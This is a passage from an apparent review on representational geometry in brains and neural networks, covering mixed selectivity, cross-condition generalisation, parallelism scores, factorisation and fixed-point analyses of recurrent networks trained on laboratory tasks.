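Later results are split on this point. *A distributed and efficient population code of mixed selectivity neurons* describes mice that had to combine two visual cues to decide whether to turn left or right. In the retrosplenial cortex, the amount of XOR information per cell was 86% lower on error trials, although the mice completed those trials with similar timing and seemed just as engaged. Dang and colleagues found no such drop in prefrontal neurons, where the average $F$ for the interaction was 0.95 on correct trials and 0.96 on errors. Both values are about what noise would give, so there was hardly any mixing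 that errors could reduce, and the result is only weak evidence against Rigotti and colleagues' account for tasks where mixing is common. In all three experiments, though, some lapse earlier in the trial could have caused both the altered activity and the mistake.

Full flexibility is also expensive. Twenty binary variables make $2^{20}$ conditions, more than a million, and maximal dimensionality needs about as many neurons as there are conditions. If the variables fall into two sets of ten that never have to be combined, Tye and colleagues' calculation brings the number down to $2^{10} + 2^{10}$, or 2,048. (Transformers come up against a related limit, and may respond with superposition, the storage of more features than there are dimensions.)

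### Generalising to conditions left out of training

On the tetrahedron, a linear readout can learn any dichotomy, but what it learns about one pair of conditions does not help with the others. *The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex* (Bernardi, Benna and colleagues, 2020) introduced cross-condition generalisation performance (CCGP) to measure how well a readout generalises to new conditions. The researcher trains a linear decoder on some conditions and measures its accuracy on the rest, instead of holding back some trials from every condition as in an ordinary decoder test. Bernardi and colleagues call a variable abstract if its CCGP is clearly above the level expected when the conditions lie at random positions.

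In the example, we train a readout for the stimulus $a$ under rule $b = +1$ and test it under rule $b = -1$. The two training points are $(1, 1, c)$ and $(-1, 1, -c)$. If the noise is equal in all directions, the best boundary lies midway between them, at right angles to the line that joins them, so the readout is $x_1 + c\,x_3$ with a threshold of zero. Its value is $\pm(1 + c^2)$ for the training points and $\pm(1 - c^2)$ for the held-out points. At $c = 0.5$ these are ±1.25 and ±0.75, and the readout still classifies both held-out conditions correctly. At $c = 1$ the held-out points lie exactly on the boundary, so the readout performs at chance on them.

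The parallelism score (PS) reaches a similar result without training a decoder. The direction in which $a$ moves the activity is $(2, 0, 2c)$ under one rule and $(2, 0, -2c)$ under the other. The score is the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\mathrm{PS}_a = \frac{1 - c^2}{1 + c^2}.$$

It is 1 for the square, 0.6 at $c = 0.5$ and 0 for the tetrahedron. In this example it also equals the readout's value on held-out points divided by its value on training points (0.75/1.25 = 0.6), so it gives the share of the safety margin that remains when the rule changes.

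Without noise, a readout at $c = 0.5$ recovers the XOR perfectly and the stimulus readout generalises perfectly, so a code can have both kinds of flexibility at once. The trade-off returns when noise is added. The table gives accuracies for independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 on each unit.

| Mixing $c$ | Participation ratio | PS for $a$ | Accuracy for $a$ under the held-out rule | Accuracy for XOR, read from unit 3 |
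|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 98% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 2.45 | 0.6 | 91% | 84% |
| 1 | 3 | 0 | 50% | 98% |

Bernardi and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations with eight conditions. They placed the conditions at the corners of a cube in a 100-dimensional space, then moved each corner in a random direction. With little noise, some displacements left both CCGP and the accuracy on arbitrary dichotomies close to 1. With five times as much noise, one measure fell smoothly as the other rose.

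A CCGP of 0.75 from a four-condition experiment is not equivalent to 0.75 from an eight-condition experiment, because the published score is an average over all the ways of choosing training conditions. With four conditions, half of the choices pair diagonally opposite points. If a readout is trained on stimulus A under rule 1 and stimulus B under rule 2, for example, stimulus and rule are confounded, and the readout performs at chance on the other two conditions. Even a perfect square therefore has an average CCGP of only 0.75. For a cube, with three of the four conditions on each side used for training, the average is 1.

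CCGP can also fall below chance. At $c = 0.5$ the XOR is perfectly decodable, but its CCGP is 0%. A readout trained for the XOR with $a$ fixed at +1 relies mainly on $b$. When $a$ is −1, $b$ has the opposite relation to the XOR, so every held-out answer is wrong. The tetrahedron, where no direction carries over to any other condition, has a CCGP of 50%.

To compute PS for a dichotomy of eight conditions, the researcher pairs each of the four conditions on one side with a different one on the other, computes the four directions between partners, and averages the six cosines between those directions. The researcher does this for all 24 possible pairings and takes the highest average as the score, without assuming in advance which conditions to pair.

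A high PS does not guarantee that a readout generalises. Suppose $a$ and $b$ each move the activity by the same distance along fixed directions that are not perpendicular. The four points then form a rhombus, and PS is 1 for both variables. But if the angle between the directions is less than 60 degrees, a readout for $a$ trained under one rule puts both held-out points on the same side of its boundary and gets one of them wrong. Generalisation can also fail if the held-out points are much closer together than the training points, or if the noise is stretched in an unfavourable direction. PS uses only the average of each condition, so it cannot detect problems with the noise.

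### Context in monkeys, parity in a small network

Bernardi and colleagues applied both measures to 1,378 neurons from the hippocampus and two prefrontal areas, the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex and the anterior cingulate cortex. Two monkeys viewed one of four images on each trial and had to release a button or keep holding it. Correct responses to two of the images earned a reward. After 50 to 70 trials, the correct action for every image reversed without any signal. The monkeys learned to treat the two sets of rules as two contexts. Once they found that the rule for one image had changed, they responded correctly at above-chance rates to images they had not yet seen since the switch.

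The design has eight conditions, which we can divide into two groups of four in 35 ways. Three of these dichotomies correspond to the task variables context, reward value and action. In the interval just before an image appeared, a linear decoder could recover most of the 35 from each area, including context and the previous trial's value and action. CCGP exceeded the level expected from random geometries for far fewer dichotomies. These included context and value in all three areas, but action only in the two prefrontal areas. The hippocampus therefore carried information about the action in a format that did not generalise.

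The average accuracy over all 35 dichotomies, which Bernardi and colleagues call shattering dimensionality, was between 0.70 and 0.75. To test whether a perfectly factorised code could explain this, they simulated conditions at the corners of a box and adjusted its sides until CCGP for the three variables matched the recordings. None of the 100 simulations for each area reached the measured accuracy. The brain's code was thus closer to the example at $c = 0.5$ than to either extreme.

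The geometry also changed during the trial. After the image appeared, the average accuracy rose to about 0.88. In the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, context was still decodable with about 0.9 accuracy, but its CCGP fell to chance, plausibly because the monkey must combine context with the image to choose an action, which requires nonlinear mixing. There were too few neurons to test this in the short interval when the monkey probably made its decision.

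On error trials, CCGP for context fell significantly in all three brain areas, by 0.107 in the hippocampus, 0.069 in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex and 0.065 in the anterior cingulate. Ordinary decoding accuracy also fell, by 0.069, 0.063 and 0.053 respectively, but these estimates were about three times as uncertain and the falls were not significant. Bernardi and colleagues take the lack of a significant fall in decoding accuracy as a sign that behaviour is related to the format of the code. Given the uncertainty, however, the monkeys' errors could have gone with either a change of format or a general loss of information about context.

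Bernardi and colleagues tested CCGP and PS on an artificial network whose task variables were known. They trained the network, which had two hidden layers of 100 units, to report whether images of handwritten digits from 1 to 8 showed an odd or even number and whether that number was above 4. A linear decoder could recover all 35 dichotomies of the eight digits from the second hidden layer with an average accuracy of 0.96, so decoding could not show which two the network had learned. Only parity and magnitude had a CCGP above the random level, and the same two stood out in PS. This was an easy case because the two variables were the network's outputs and the second hidden layer came just before them. Still, it shows that CCGP can identify trained variables when decodability cannot, and researchers have since used CCGP on language models.

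### Factorised populations of mixed units

As the 45-degree turn of the flat code showed, rotating activation space changes the units' activations but not the geometry. In the example with $c = 0.5$, one such rotation, a half-turn about the line on which all three activations are equal, gives units with the activations

$$\frac{-a + 2b + ab}{3}, \qquad \frac{2a - b + ab}{3}, \qquad \frac{2a + 2b - 0.5\,ab}{3}.$$

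Before the rotation, two units were pure and one responded only to the product. After it, all three are nonlinear mixed, but the participation ratio is still 2.45 and PS is still 0.6. A linear readout also performs exactly as before if its weights are rotated in the same way. Counting unit types is therefore a poor way to tell whether the population is factorised.

The census does provide some information. A population with only pure and linear mixed units cannot have an XOR direction under any rotation, because adding up responses without a product term never creates one. If the researcher finds nonlinear mixed units, they still need to measure at the population level how strong the product terms are compared with the single-variable terms, and whether the product terms line up across units.

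Recordings are consistent with this. When Bernardi and colleagues plotted each neuron's decoding weights for pairs of variables, the neurons were spread almost evenly between the axes, with no cluster of specialised neurons. They then removed neurons from the analysis, starting with either the most specialised or those with the largest weights overall. CCGP declined at a similar rate in both cases, so specialised neurons were not what made the variables abstract. *Neural geometry in the human hippocampus enables generalization across spatial position and gaze* (Chericoni, Diao and colleagues, 2026) reports a related result in people who chased virtual prey with a joystick. Single neurons had mixed responses to gaze direction and to the positions of the player, the prey and a predator, while the population geometry supported generalisation across position and gaze.

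Neuroscientists often divide each neuron's activity by its own standard deviation, so that a few very active cells do not dominate the analysis. This normalisation breaks the invariance, so two networks with identical geometry could get very different scores. In the original version of the example, with negligible noise, it would double the activation of unit 3, turn $c = 0.5$ into $c = 1$ and lower PS from 0.6 to 0. In the rotated version, PS would fall only to about 0.57, because the three units vary by similar amounts. Bernardi and colleagues normalised their recordings in this way but not the activations of the digit network.

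### Separate subspaces without parallel directions

CCGP and PS work best with a few binary variables. Lindsey and Issa (2024) proposed a measure for variables that aren't binary, such as an object's pose or a photograph's background, in *Factorized visual representations in the primate visual system and deep neural networks*. It compares subspaces instead of single directions.

To measure the factorisation of pose, for example, they take a set of base images and vary only the pose in each. The resulting variance in the activity, averaged over the base images, is $V_{\text{pose}}$. They then average the activity over the poses of each base image, which leaves only the differences due to everything else, and find the principal components that hold 90% of the variance of these averages. These components span the subspace of the other variables. If $V_{\text{pose}\mid\text{other}}$ is the part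 of the pose variance that falls inside this subspace, then

$$\text{factorisation} = 1 - \frac{V_{\text{pose}\mid\text{other}}}{V_{\text{pose}}}, \qquad \text{invariance} = 1 - \frac{V_{\text{pose}}}{V_{\text{all}}},$$

where $V_{\text{all}}$ is the variance over all the images. A network can prevent pose from interfering with object recognition in either of two ways. It can become invariant, so that pose hardly affects the activity, or it can keep the information about pose in directions that the other variables do not use. Only a factorised code allows a later stage to read out both the object and its pose.

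Factorisation in this sense is a weaker requirement than parallel directions. In the three-unit example, averaging over $a$ removes both the first and third activations, so the subspace of the other variable is the axis of unit 2. Changing $a$ never moves the activity along that axis. By Lindsey and Issa's formula, the factorisation of $a$ is therefore 1 for every value of $c$, including the value that gives the tetrahedron, where PS is 0 and CCGP is at chance. Anyone claiming that a network has a factorised code needs to specify the measure, because a variable can be encoded outside the other variables' subspace and still have no consistent direction.

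Lindsey and Issa first analysed existing recordings from two areas of the macaque visual system, V4 and the inferior temporal cortex (IT), a later stage of object processing. In the images, the object varied independently of its position, pose and background. Both factorisation and invariance were higher in IT than in V4. Directions in a high-dimensional space tend to be nearly perpendicular by chance, which inflates factorisation, but the scores in both areas exceeded those for data with shuffled object labels.

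They then tested how much a decoder benefits from factorisation. They left the spread of activity within each object class unchanged, but rotated the class averages so that the differences between objects lay along the directions in which each object's own activity varied most. This preserved the amounts of variance within and between classes, and therefore the invariance. The accuracy of a decoder for 64 objects fell sharply in both areas. Because they altered the data after recording, the result shows that a linear decoder relies on factorisation but doesn't test how the monkey uses the code.

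To study artificial vision networks, Lindsey and Issa generated ten variations of each of 100 scenes for each of four properties (background, lighting, object pose and camera viewpoint). They presented all 4,000 images to many networks with different architectures and training objectives. In their final layers, trained networks factorised all four properties more strongly than an untrained network did. Training generally increased invariance to background and lighting but reduced invariance to pose and viewpoint. So training to recognise objects, or to learn from unlabelled images, did not simply remove information that seems irrelevant to an object's identity.

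Across 12 datasets from monkeys and humans, networks with stronger factorisation also tended to predict brain activity and behaviour better. Invariance to background and lighting was similarly related to how well networks predicted these data, but invariance to pose and viewpoint was unrelated or negatively related. The relation for factorisation held among networks with the same architecture. Factorisation and classification accuracy together also predicted a network's scores better than accuracy alone, whereas adding overall dimensionality to accuracy gave no such improvement for the neural and brain-imaging data. Because these results are correlational, Lindsey and Issa suggest training networks directly for factorisation, which would test whether it makes them more like the brain or only accompanies something else that does.

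## Do the measures recover the computation in recurrent networks trained on known tasks?

The measures are most likely to recover the computation in small recurrent networks trained on laboratory tasks. The experimenter chooses the task variables, presents every combination of them and knows the exact rule that turns one hidden state into the next. Researchers can use that rule to work out how the network performs the task, independently of the measures, and compare the result with what they infer from the geometry.

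### A decision that depends on a cue

The most studied of these tasks comes from *Context-dependent computation by recurrent dynamics in prefrontal cortex* (Mante, Sussillo and colleagues, 2013), in which two monkeys viewed a patch of moving red and green dots. A cue indicated whether to judge the main direction of motion or the main colour, and the monkey answered by looking at one of two targets. Both signals varied in strength from trial to trial, and colour could favour one target while motion favoured the other.

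The researchers recorded 388 single units and 1,014 multi-unit signals in and around the frontal eye field, a prefrontal area involved in eye movements. They reduced the population activity to its first 12 principal components, then used regression to estimate how strongly each unit's activity depended on choice, motion, colour and context. For each variable, the coefficients of all the units form a direction in activation space. Finally, the researchers made the four directions perpendicular, so the right angles between them are not evidence of a factorised code. The variables' distinct patterns of coefficients before this step are better evidence.

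Single units mixed the variables in all combinations and did not form separate clusters, but most of the variables could be separated in the population activity. The exception was one monkey in which the directions for colour and choice nearly coincided. Mante and colleagues also found that the irrelevant signal still reached these cells. Colour was present in the activity even when the monkey was judging motion and its choices hardly depended on colour, so decoding colour would not have shown which signal the monkey was using.

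A recurrent network trained on the same task reproduced the main features of the recordings. In *A geometric framework for understanding dynamic information integration in context-dependent computation*, Zhang, Liu and Chen (2021) trained 20 networks on a version of the task with a delay between the cue and the dots, and reported four types of "mixed" unit. Three of the types responded to both values of one variable: both cues (about 11.6% of units), both colours (11.3%) or both directions of motion (21.8%). Under the definitions of pure and mixed selectivity given earlier, these units do not mix different variables. Only the fourth type, about 21.6% of units, responded to both the rule and the stimulus.

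During the cue and the delay, three principal components explained about 92% of the variance. A binary rule needs only one direction, so the other two probably reflect changes over time that both contexts share. The paths for the two contexts moved apart while the cue was on, then came closer together during the delay without merging. The geometry therefore shows that the network retained the rule after the cue ended, but not how the rule later determined which input the network used.

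### Selecting one input

To find out how, researchers look for fixed points, which are hidden states that the network's update rule leaves unchanged while the external input is constant. In practice they include "slow points", where the state changes very little over the length of a trial. Near a fixed point $h^*$, a linear approximation describes the dynamics:

$$h_t - h^* \approx J\,(h_{t-1} - h^*).$$

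The Jacobian matrix $J$ describes how a small displacement changes in one step. Displacements shrink along stable directions and grow along unstable ones, and a fixed point with both kinds of direction is a saddle. If displacements along one direction neither shrink nor grow, there can be a line of fixed points, called a line attractor. The network can then store a running total as the position of its state on the line.

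Mante and colleagues used an approximate line attractor and a "selection vector" to explain how the network performs the task. The selection vector $\ell$ determines how far an input eventually moves the state along the line. If $r$ is the direction of the line, scaled so that $\ell \cdot r = 1$, an input that displaces the state by $b$ leaves it displaced by $(\ell \cdot b)\,r$ once the other components of the displacement have decayed.

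A made-up example has one axis for choice, one for motion and one for colour. The line attractor runs along the choice axis, and a pulse of motion evidence moves the state to (0, 1, 0). In the motion context the selection vector is (1, 1, 0), and in the colour context it is (1, 0, 1). If all displacements off the line halve at each step, the same pulse has these effects:

| Time after the pulse | Motion context | Colour context |
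|---|---|---|
| 0 steps | (0, 1, 0) | (0, 1, 0) |
| 1 step | (0.5, 0.5, 0) | (0, 0.5, 0) |
| 2 steps | (0.75, 0.25, 0) | (0, 0.25, 0) |
| Many steps | (1, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |

The motion axis, the choice axis and the first response to the pulse are the same in both contexts, and only the way the state relaxes differs. In a real network, the cue also shifts the state to another region of activation space, where the Jacobian has a different selection vector. An analysis of subspaces can locate the two inputs and the choice and show that only the relevant input builds up along the choice axis, but explaining why requires the Jacobian.

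### Clusters of units in networks that learn many tasks

A network that performs many tasks could use a separate group of units for each task, or all its units for every task. *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs* (Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo, 2024) built on a 2019 experiment in which Guangyu Robert Yang and colleagues trained single networks of 256 units on 20 tasks. Some tasks required the network to respond towards a stimulus or, in "anti" versions, away from it. Others involved comparing stimuli, remembering them or judging whether two of them matched. One input unit per task indicated which task to perform.

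Yang's team measured each unit's task variance, which is how much its noise-free activity varies across the stimuli of one task. This shows in which tasks a unit carries information about the stimulus, but not what that information is. In an example network, grouping units with similar task variances across the 20 tasks gave about 15 clusters. When the team silenced one cluster at a time, they found that silencing some clusters impaired performance on a family of tasks with a shared component, such as the anti tasks or decisions about one of the two kinds of stimulus.

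For any two tasks A and B, the same measure gives each unit a score between −1 and +1:

$$\mathrm{FTV} = \frac{\mathrm{TV}(A) - \mathrm{TV}(B)}{\mathrm{TV}(A) + \mathrm{TV}(B)}.$$

When A and B were the two contexts of the context-dependent decision task, most units fell into three groups, with scores near +1, −1 and 0. Silencing the group near +1 made the network fail in context A but left other tasks intact. Silencing the group near 0 impaired all the decision tasks. The connections were consistent with these roles, since the two specialised groups inhibited each other and both sent input to the shared group. The lesions confirmed that the selectivity of single units was a good guide to their function in this network.

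But this success depended on the activation function, the nonlinear function that converts a unit's summed input into its activation. The researchers trained 256 networks with different settings. More than 80% of those with softplus or ReLU units, whose activations are never negative and have no upper limit, had more than five clusters. About 80% of those with tanh units, whose activations range from −1 to 1, or with a version of tanh cut off at zero, had only two clusters, the fewest the clustering method allowed.

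Driscoll and colleagues found that tanh networks have the same kind of organisation, but not along the axes of single units. They trained networks on 15 similar tasks, computed each unit's variance in every period of every task, and measured which periods had correlated patterns of variance across units. The correlations were similar in tanh and softplus networks, even though the tanh networks had no clear blocks of specialised units. Their explanation is that a network uses perpendicular subspaces for computations that might interfere with each other, and that a penalty on activity aligns these subspaces with single units if activations cannot be negative. This can't be the whole explanation, because the cut-off version of tanh is also never negative, yet it produced few clusters in the 20-task experiment.

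The grouping also depended on the training schedule. When networks learned the tasks one after another, with a method that protected connections important for earlier tasks, the three groups for the two contexts largely merged into one broad distribution, similar to the one in recordings from the monkeys' frontal eye field.

### Which tasks need distinct subpopulations

A task may require clusters, or clusters may be just one of several arrangements that work. In 2022, Alexis Dubreuil and colleagues tested this by describing each unit of a trained network by its connection parameters, fitting a statistical distribution to these parameters, and drawing new networks at random from the distribution. If networks drawn from a single Gaussian population still performed the task, the task did not need distinct subpopulations. A single population was enough for a simple perceptual decision, for comparing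 two remembered magnitudes and for combining two senses. The context-dependent decision and a task of matching a stimulus to an earlier one needed several populations.

We can see why by looking at gain, the slope of a unit's activation function at its current level of input. Suppose unit $i$ receives the two inputs $A$ and $B$ with weights $a_i$ and $b_i$, and contributes to the choice with weight $n_i$. For small inputs, the total drive towards a choice is

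$$\sum_i n_i\, g_i\,(a_i A + b_i B),$$

where $g_i$ is the unit's gain. A context cue changes the gains by pushing units onto steeper or flatter parts of their activation functions. In a large single Gaussian population, the gains average out to one common factor, and the drive is $\bar g\,(\alpha A + \beta B)$ with fixed $\alpha$ and $\beta$. The cue can then strengthen or weaken both inputs together, but cannot favour one over the other. With two populations, one passing on $A$ and the other $B$, the drive is $g_1 A + g_2 B$. A cue that sets the gains to 1 and 0.1 selects $A$, and the reverse selects $B$.

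*Shaping dynamics with multiple populations in low-rank recurrent networks* (Beiran, Dubreuil and colleagues, 2021) analyzes networks whose connectivity restricts their collective activity to $R$ dimensions. Having only one population strongly limits a network's possible dynamics, but a network with enough populations can approximate any $R$-dimensional dynamical system. Dimensionality alone therefore does not determine what a network can compute.

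Subpopulations also show a limit of measures that don't change when activation space is rotated. The nonlinearity acts on each unit separately, so if selection works by changing the gains of particular units, we need to know which units they are. These measures discard that information.

### Dynamical motifs shared between tasks

Driscoll and colleagues looked for dynamical motifs to explain why silencing one cluster impaired a whole family of tasks. A dynamical motif is an arrangement of fixed points, and the flow around them, that performs one part of a computation. In the simplest case, a network received a direction on a circle, held it in memory and later responded in that direction. During the delay, the network's state settled on a ring of fixed points, with one position for each remembered direction. The ring lay in directions of state space that do not affect the output. When the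 signal to respond arrived, the ring rotated into directions that drive the output.

Two rings in two tasks could be the same structure or merely look alike. To tell which, the researchers blended the constant inputs of the two tasks, $(1-\alpha)\,u_1 + \alpha\,u_2$, and found the fixed points at about 20 values of $\alpha$ from 0 to 1. They counted the motif as shared if the fixed points moved smoothly and kept their stability. In networks trained on 15 tasks, several tasks that required remembering a direction shared one ring. Two tasks that required remembering a category shared a pair of separate stable points, which stored the category and discarded the exact direction.

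By contrast, a delayed anti response and an immediate response towards the stimulus took place in mostly separate subspaces, and the relevant fixed point jumped as the inputs were blended. The geometry and the dynamics were consistent in this case. However, a jump is weaker evidence than a smooth path, because blending the inputs differently might have connected the two fixed points.

The lesion results fitted this account. Silencing a cluster that was active during delayed responses left the fixed points of the stimulus period almost unchanged but largely prevented the ring from rotating towards the output, and performance fell only on tasks with a delayed response. Linking clusters to motifs involved some judgement, because the cut-off between clusters was arbitrary and the researchers combined adjacent clusters for two of the six lesions.

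The researchers also found shared motifs in networks almost ten times larger and without noise, which suggests that networks don't share motifs only because they are short of units. *A neural circuit framework for economic choice* also reports sharing, in 20 networks that each learned five choice tasks. While the network received the task cue, four of the tasks used largely overlapping subspaces. A nearly perpendicular subspace was used for the fifth task, in which the options appeared one after another and had to be remembered.

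### Do different networks find the same solution?

The evidence so far comes from a few kinds of network, and a network with a different architecture or random starting point might solve the same task differently. In *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (2019), Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues trained 2,880 networks on each of three tasks, using four architectures, two activation functions, three sizes, four strengths of weight penalty and 30 random seeds. The tasks were remembering three bits, producing a sine wave of a given frequency, and context-dependent integration, a version of the cued decision in which the output is a running total.

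They compared the networks' geometry with SVCCA, which keeps the principal components that hold about 95% of each network's variance, then finds the linear transformations that best correlate the two networks' activity. Rotating or stretching the activity barely changes the score. Even so, networks clustered by architecture and activation function in all three tasks. In the integration task, untrained and trained ReLU networks were on average more similar to each other than either was to trained tanh networks, so the geometry reflected the type of unit more than whether the network could do the task.

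To compare dynamics, Maheswaranathan and colleagues turned each network's fixed points into a graph. They started the network close to each fixed point 100 times and recorded where its state went. In the three-bit task, eight stable points at the corners of a cube store the eight possible memories, with saddles between them. *Computation-through-Dynamics Benchmark* describes the one-bit version, in which a large enough input pulse carries the state over a saddle to the other stable point. The graphs were very similar across architectures, but the researchers excluded the networks with an unusual number of fixed points (fewer than 10%), which makes the agreement look somewhat stronger than it was.

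The result for context-dependent integration was less clear. Every architecture formed an approximate line attractor, but the arrangement of points along it still clustered by activation function. Networks without gates (units that control how much of the old state to keep) integrated along a single direction, while gated networks used many. Counting dimensions would therefore have made a difference in architecture look like a difference in the task.

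Turner, Dabholkar and Barak (2021), in *Charting and Navigating the Space of Solutions for Recurrent Neural Networks*, found much more variety, even without changing the architecture. They trained 400 networks of 20 to 50 units on each of three tasks that involved comparing two pulses or reproducing a time interval. Networks that performed equally well in training often behaved differently in tests with longer delays or stronger pulses. In the interval task, for example, some networks used the same path through activation space to time both the original interval and its reproduction, while others used a separate path for each. Some of the networks with separate paths went on oscillating if the interval was too long.

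These solutions depend on activity that keeps changing, so fixed points were not enough to classify them. The researchers simulated each network for a long time and merged states that had the same output, past inputs and future. This reduced each network's dynamics to a small graph, and four graphs covered 93% of the 400 interval networks. For context-dependent integration, they found only quantitative differences, in line with the earlier study. They conjecture that a task allows fewer solutions when it requires an informative output at every moment, whereas their own three tasks required one only at the end.

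Ordinary training may also find only some of the possible solutions. In *Discovering Alternative Solutions Beyond the Simplicity Bias in Recurrent Neural Networks*, Qian and Pehlevan (2025) trained a reference network, then trained a second network with a penalty if its activity could linearly predict the reference network's activity. They excluded the output directions from the penalty because two networks that perform the same task must agree there. They then trained a third network to differ from the first two.

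All 40 standard networks integrated the cued input along line attractors. The penalised networks used oscillations, and in the first of these networks the two contexts differed in the shape of the path that activity followed instead of the region of activation space it passed through. A linear readout recovered the context less accurately from this network than from a standard one, while a nonlinear readout did much better. A linear probe would therefore have underestimated how well the network represented the context, which it needed for the task. The penalised networks were usually somewhat less accurate than standard ones under the training conditions, but they were more accurate in some very noisy conditions.

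Networks trained on the same task can also develop different mechanisms without a penalty during training. Yamaguti and Nakamura (2026), in *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks*, trained 20 networks of 100 units each to switch their average activity between four frequency bands. The networks switched by activating different units, by shifting the mean activity so that the same units oscillated at another frequency, or by changing the relative timing of units so that some rhythms cancelled out in the average. The mechanism used to switch between a given pair of rhythms varied across training runs.

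| Study | How it compared networks | What varied |
|---|---|---|
| Maheswaranathan and colleagues | Linear alignment of activity; graphs of fixed points | Geometry varied with architecture, fixed points much less |
| Turner and colleagues | Tests outside the training range; graphs of reduced dynamics | Mechanism, in three tasks out of four |
| Qian and Pehlevan | Linear prediction of activity; fixed points; decoding | Geometry and mechanism, under a penalty |
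| Yamaguti and Nakamura | Amplitude, mean activity and timing of each unit | Mechanism for each pair of rhythms |

The same uncertainty affects models fitted to the monkey recordings. Soldado-Magraner, Mante and Sahani (2024), in *Inferring context-dependent computations through linear approximations of prefrontal cortex dynamics*, found that two models fitted the prefrontal responses equally well, one in which the recurrent dynamics changed with context and one in which the inputs did. In *Recurrent dynamics of prefrontal cortex during context-dependent decision-making*, a network trained to match the recorded neurons one to one had a grid of fixed points instead of a line attractor. The activity measured in this task is therefore compatible with at least three mechanisms.

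### What the geometry could predict

Geometry can still give partial information about a network's mechanism. Turner and colleagues trained a classifier to predict a network's type of solution from features of its activity during ordinary trials, such as how curved a path was or how closely two paths ran together. The classifier did better than chance, but confused the two most common types in the interval task, which behave alike during training and differ only afterwards.

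In the 15-task networks, patterns of variance also predicted which tasks would be easy to add. Driscoll and colleagues trained networks on all tasks but one, froze the connections and trained only the input weights that signal the missing task. Most tasks benefited from the earlier training. The three tasks with a period unlike any in the other tasks were the likely exceptions, and the networks did perform worse on two of them than when the whole network was trained on them. In a more direct test, earlier training on two tasks that contained the right motifs helped about as much as training on all 14.

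Yang's team found perhaps the clearest link between the format of a network's activity and how the network uses it. They averaged each task's activity into one point and found that adding a delay moved the point in nearly the same direction for responses towards a stimulus as for responses away from it. The parallelism score measures this kind of regularity. They then gave the networks the input for the anti task plus the input for the delayed response minus the input for the immediate one. The networks performed the delayed anti task well, although they had never received this combination of inputs. The same arithmetic failed for a matching task, so the networks had learned only some relations between tasks in a form they could recombine.

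In these networks, geometric measures identified the directions that carried the inputs, the context and the choice, and showed which tasks used the same part of activation space. Researchers needed lesions to show that a network relied on particular units, and they needed the Jacobian and fixed points to explain how it selected an input or held a memory. When they compared many networks on one task, networks that performed similarly did not always have similar geometry, and on some tasks their mechanisms also differed.

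## How does training decide whether a code is mixed or factorised?

Two networks can perform the same task equally well with different geometry, and much of the difference comes from their training. The geometry depends on the arrangement of the inputs, the outputs the network has to produce, its activation function, its initial weights and the other tasks it learns. These influences are easiest to separate in small feedforward networks, which process each input in a single pass and keep no hidden state between inputs.

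### Inputs, labels and the activation function

In *Task structure and nonlinearity jointly determine learned representational geometry*, Alleman and colleagues trained networks with one hidden layer on four clusters of noisy input points. Two clusters had one label and two had the other. In most experiments they trained only the weights into the hidden layer, but networks with trainable output weights behaved essentially the same way.

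When the cluster centres were random, tanh and ReLU networks both learned the labels. In tanh networks, the geometry of the hidden layer came to resemble that of the labels. PS and CCGP for the label were high, and the other two pairings of the clusters, which the networks were not trained on, became harder to decode during training. In ReLU networks, these two pairings became easier to decode, and the hidden layer kept more of the arrangement of the inputs.

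A hidden layer that keeps the label and discards everything else also has a PS of 1, so a high PS in this experiment is not enough to show that a code is factorised. The researchers therefore also trained networks to output two labels for each cluster. The four combinations of labels form a square, and tanh networks again followed the labels more closely than ReLU networks did. Roughly half of the ReLU units came to respond mainly to a single cluster.

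The slope of the activation function explains the difference. If $w$ is the vector of a hidden unit's input weights, $x_i$ the centre of cluster $i$ and $\varepsilon_i$ the error signal that reaches the unit for that cluster, each training step changes the weights in proportion to

$$\sum_i \varepsilon_i\, f'(w\cdot x_i)\, x_i,$$

where $f'$ is the slope. Suppose clusters 1 and 2 share a label and a ReLU unit happens to respond only to cluster 1. Its slope is 1 for cluster 1 and 0 for cluster 2, so only cluster 1 changes the weights and the unit becomes more specialised. A tanh unit levels off as its response to cluster 1 grows. Cluster 1 then loses influence, cluster 2 catches up, and the unit ends up responding to the label.

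To test this explanation, Alleman and colleagues capped the ReLU function at 1, so that it levelled off at both ends. The networks then behaved almost exactly like tanh networks. A version of tanh cut off at zero also levels off at both ends, which may explain why it produced few clusters of specialised units in the 20-task recurrent networks, even though its activations are never negative.

Input geometry also had an effect. The researchers varied it from a tetrahedron to a square with same-label clusters at opposite corners. This square is the flat code with the correct response as the label. On the square, neither tanh nor ReLU networks gave the label a high PS. A small departure from the square made tanh networks discard most of the input geometry, while ReLU networks changed gradually. Tanh networks trained with added noise needed a larger departure. The difference between activation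 functions also appeared in networks with five or ten hidden layers and in image classifiers, although its size varied.

### What a linear network settles on

Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, derived how PS changes during training in a network simple enough to solve exactly. For two binary variables, let $\nu$ be the variance along the direction of their product divided by the variance along the direction of the variable of interest. In the three-unit code $(a, b, c\,ab)$ this ratio is $c^2$, and PS is $(1-\nu)/(1+\nu)$. With $\nu_x$ for the inputs and $\nu_y$ for the target outputs, a network with one hidden layer and no nonlinearity ends training with

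$$\mathrm{PS} = \frac{1-\sqrt{\nu_x\nu_y}}{1+\sqrt{\nu_x\nu_y}}.$$

Suppose the inputs form a tetrahedron, so $\nu_x = 1$. If the targets are only the two variables, $\nu_y$ is 0 and PS rises to 1. If the network must also output the XOR at full strength, $\nu_y$ is 1 and PS is 0. With the XOR at half strength, $\nu_y$ is 0.25 and PS is 1/3.

The derivation assumes symmetric data and a readout that is always optimal for the current hidden layer, so the numbers are at best a guide to larger networks. But PS is 1 in the formula if *either* $\nu_x$ or $\nu_y$ is zero, which matters for any trained system because parallel directions can come from the outputs the network was trained to produce or can already exist in the inputs.

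The inputs matter more in ReLU networks. Yang and colleagues found that, even with perfectly factorised targets, PS before the activation function reaches 1 only if the product of the variables has no more variance in the inputs than each variable does. As the product dominates the inputs more, PS falls towards −1. They also proved that, in very wide networks, ReLU and a tanh-like function can never raise a positive PS and generally lower it. In the language model Gemma 4, removing the nonlinearity from the last MLP raised PS for all 18 bilingual word relations they tested, but it improved the accuracy of linear probes on held-out words by only about one percentage point on average.

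### Many tasks with shared variables

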